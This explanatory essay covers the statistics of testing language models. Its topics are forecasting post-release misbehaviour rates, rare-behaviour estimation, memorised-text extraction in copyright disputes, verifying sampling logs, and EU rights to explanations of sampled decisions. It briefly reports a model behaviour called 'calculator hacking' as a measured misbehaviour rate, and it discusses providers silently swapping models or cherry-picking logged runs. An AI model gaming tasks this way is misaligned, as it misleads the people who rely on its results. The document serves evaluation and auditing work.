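OpenAI has tested whether unselected conversations predict behaviour better than selected ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next response. They compared the misbehaviour rates in these responses with the rates after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted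 the direction correctly 92 percent of the time. Prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused trouble before predicted it correctly only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of the rates themselves were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. One kind of misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 responses, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think better engineering could reduce.

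Developers may also need to forecast failures too rare to appear in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a bad response to each test query, then extrapolated from the ten highest values how the maximum would grow with more queries. 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. The method assumes that test and real queries come from the same distribution, and its results are sensitive to the choice of test queries.

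*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare, severe behaviour without access to the model's weights. The method generates prompts from an artificial distribution and moves in stages towards those that cause the most severe behaviour, such as extremely long responses. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages, the estimated probability of passing all three is 1 in 1,000. The method uses greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are reference measures for comparing models and don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour. If a company quoted such a figure as its tool's failure rate, it would be using evidence from artificial prompts to make a claim about applicants.

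### Extracting memorised text

Tests of whether models have memorised training data face the same problems of rates and selection, and lawyers in copyright cases now rely on the results. The standard test runs the model once on the start of a training document, often 50 tokens, and records only whether greedy decoding reproduces the next 50 exactly.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed what this test can miss. In one example, Pythia 12B, an open model, reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage under greedy decoding. The correct next token was only its second choice, so the rest of the text diverged and the test recorded a failure. Under top-k sampling with k = 40 and T = 1, the same model produces the whole passage with probability 16.2 percent. If q is that probability, the number of attempts n that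 gives a chance c of seeing the passage at least once is

```
n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − q)
```

For this passage, 17 attempts give a 95 percent chance.

A copy with one comma changed fails an exact-match test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts any continuation within five token edits of the original as a near copy. There are far too many such continuations to check one by one, and reliably estimating a total probability of 0.001 by sampling takes about 100,000 runs. The paper instead uses a beam search that keeps 20 partial texts at each step and considers only tokens that top-k sampling would allow. Adding the exact probabilities of the finished texts within five edits gives a lower bound on the total, with about as much computation as 20 samples. For one passage of *The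 Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14 percent chance of producing an exact copy and at least a 72 percent chance of producing a near copy. Greedy decoding produced a near copy, which an exact-match test would not have counted.

They also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The table shows the share of passages that counted as extracted:

| Test | Exact copy | Within five token edits |
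|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 under top-k sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

All four cases use the same weights and passages. The rows differ in decoding policy and the columns in the criterion for counting two texts as the same, so an extraction rate means little unless the analyst states both the policy and the criterion.

### Attempts and evidence in copyright cases

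A passage with probability 0.001 takes a thousand attempts on average to appear, and litigants disagree about whether text that needs so many attempts should count as memorized. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which alleges that GPT models "memorized" its articles. OpenAI replied in its February 2024 motion to dismiss that the newspaper had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to obtain its examples.

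This is a strong objection to any claim about how often ordinary users see Times articles, because if a passage appears once in 10,000 attempts, the lower bound on its rate is only 0.0005 percent. It barely weakens the claim that the model has memorised the text, unless a model that had never seen the text could also produce it within that many attempts.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how likely Llama 3.1 70B is to produce a long passage by luck. They paired books in its training data with books that the same writers published after training ended. They removed quotations from older works and found the most probable 50-token passage in each later book. Those probabilities ranged from about 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even at 10⁻²¹, a 95 percent chance of seeing the passage once would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. Luck therefore can't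 explain an exact copy of that length found within tens of thousands of attempts, which is why they reject the comparison with a monkey at a typewriter.

One log can be strong evidence of memorisation even if someone searched a million runs to find it. The auditor must also see the prompt, because a capable model can repeat any text it is given. The length of the copy matters too, because a model can sometimes predict a short passage it has not memorised. On 10-token Wikipedia passages, greedy decoding from OLMo 2 reproduced 7.54 percent of those in its training data and about 1.84 percent of newer passages it could not have memorised, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text.

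The two sides may also be arguing about different quantities. By this comparison, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book is likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. A model may have memorised a text without readily producing it, so a failed extraction is not evidence that the text was absent from the training data. A small number of extracted examples can also mislead. Carlini, in *privacy copyright and generative models*, explains that his team stopped after extracting about 600 examples from GPT-2 because these were enough to make their point about privacy, so the number is a minimum and partly reflects how long they searched.

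Litigants also dispute whether a language model may do the testing. Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports that defendants in the Mosaic copyright case objected to a proposed witness who had relied on ChatGPT's answers about whether a model had memorised works. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports that, a month later, a proposed class of authors told a federal judge in California that their expert's use of a language model for testing was no reason to exclude his opinion. Neither report describes a court's decision on these arguments.

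### Checking that a log is authentic

So far we have assumed that the log is authentic, but the company might have edited it, or its provider might have run a cheaper version of the model without telling anyone. Either could also have made an honest mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that stopped its software from sampling the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks.

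Their method, Token-DiFR, checks a log by replaying it. The verifier runs the logged text through a trusted copy of the model, recreates the Gumbel noise from the recorded random seed, and works out which token the sampler should have picked at each position. The score for a token is the amount by which the expected token's sum beats the logged token's, where T is the temperature and g the noise:

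```
score = (z_expected + T · g_expected) − (z_logged + T · g_logged)
```

In the one-token version of the screening tool, the logits were 1.79 for "yes" and 1.10 for "no", and the noise values in the earlier example were 0.1 and 1.5. At T = 1, adding the noise to the logits gives 1.89 for "yes" and 2.60 for "no", so "no" is the expected token. A log with "no" therefore scores zero, while one altered to "yes" would score 0.71.

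Even when everyone is honest, rounding differences sometimes change the expected token, though more than 98 percent of tokens match, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens. In tests on open models, 300 tokens were enough to detect that a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits. Detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 could take a few thousand tokens, and was difficult for one model when the verifier and provider used different hardware. A one-word answer is too short for a reliable check, but several thousand tokens of reasoning can be enough.

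The method needs the weights, the seed and the sampler's code, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Checking requests made at temperature zero doesn't require the seed, but a dishonest provider could run the right model for those requests and a worse one for the rest.

Even when the match is perfect, a company that chooses its own seeds could have rerun the application until it got the answer it wanted and logged only that run. If the chance of "no" is 0.3, getting a "no" would take three or four runs on average. The log would pass every check because the model did produce the logged response. To prevent this, the company would have to commit to a seed before each run, for example by deriving it from the application number under a published rule, and keep a record of every run.

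### The applicant's legal rights

An applicant in the European Union can demand an explanation without being an auditor. If a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

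The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this duty in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

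The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For a tool that samples its answers, this usually means reporting a change in probability, such as the employment gap doubling the chance of a "no". An auditor can't determine this change from the log of one run.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including tools that filter job applications. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an affected person can require "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, here the employer, not on the model's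 provider. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that this year's amending law left it unchanged. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so an employer could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply. The GDPR right doesn't depend on when Article 86 takes effect.

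### Whether to disclose that a rerun might differ

Neither law mentions random sampling, and C-203/22 did not concern a system that samples its answers. It is therefore debatable whether a truthful explanation must mention that a rerun might have produced a different outcome.

One answer is that the explanation must mention the random draw. The Court asked for the procedure actually applied, and the draw was part of it. An explanation that mentions only the employment gap implies that the gap determined the outcome, when the same application would have received a "yes" in six runs out of ten. An applicant who knew this might ask for a human review or apply again, but people are unlikely to guess it from one response. Reif and colleagues cite a study by Swoopes and colleagues in which seeing a single response led to undue trust, while seeing several helped people understand that the model's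 answers vary.

The opposite answer is that the law requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision that was made, not of other possible decisions. A tired recruiter might also have decided differently the next morning, and no one expects the rejection letter to mention it. The random draw also provides no information about the applicant, who mainly needs to know what counted against the application. Disclosing that the outcome could have been different could encourage people to resubmit until they succeed, and a company that uses a closed model may not know the probabilities without paying for many reruns.

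The comparison with the recruiter is weaker than it looks because a company can put its tool back in roughly the same state and repeat the decision a hundred times, which nobody can do with a recruiter. The company also chose a tool that samples. The cost of measuring the rate is a better objection. It is a reason not to demand a precise figure, but it doesn't justify leaving out the fact that the tool samples. Leaving out the chance of another answer would mislead hardly anyone if that chance was one in a thousand, but if it was six in ten, an explanation that implies the application could only have failed is false.

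If the company reran the tool 100 times on this application and got 30 rejections, it can truthfully tell the applicant that the chance of rejection is roughly 21 to 40 percent. If it has only the one log, it can still say that the tool's answers are partly random and that nobody has measured how often the tool would reject this application.
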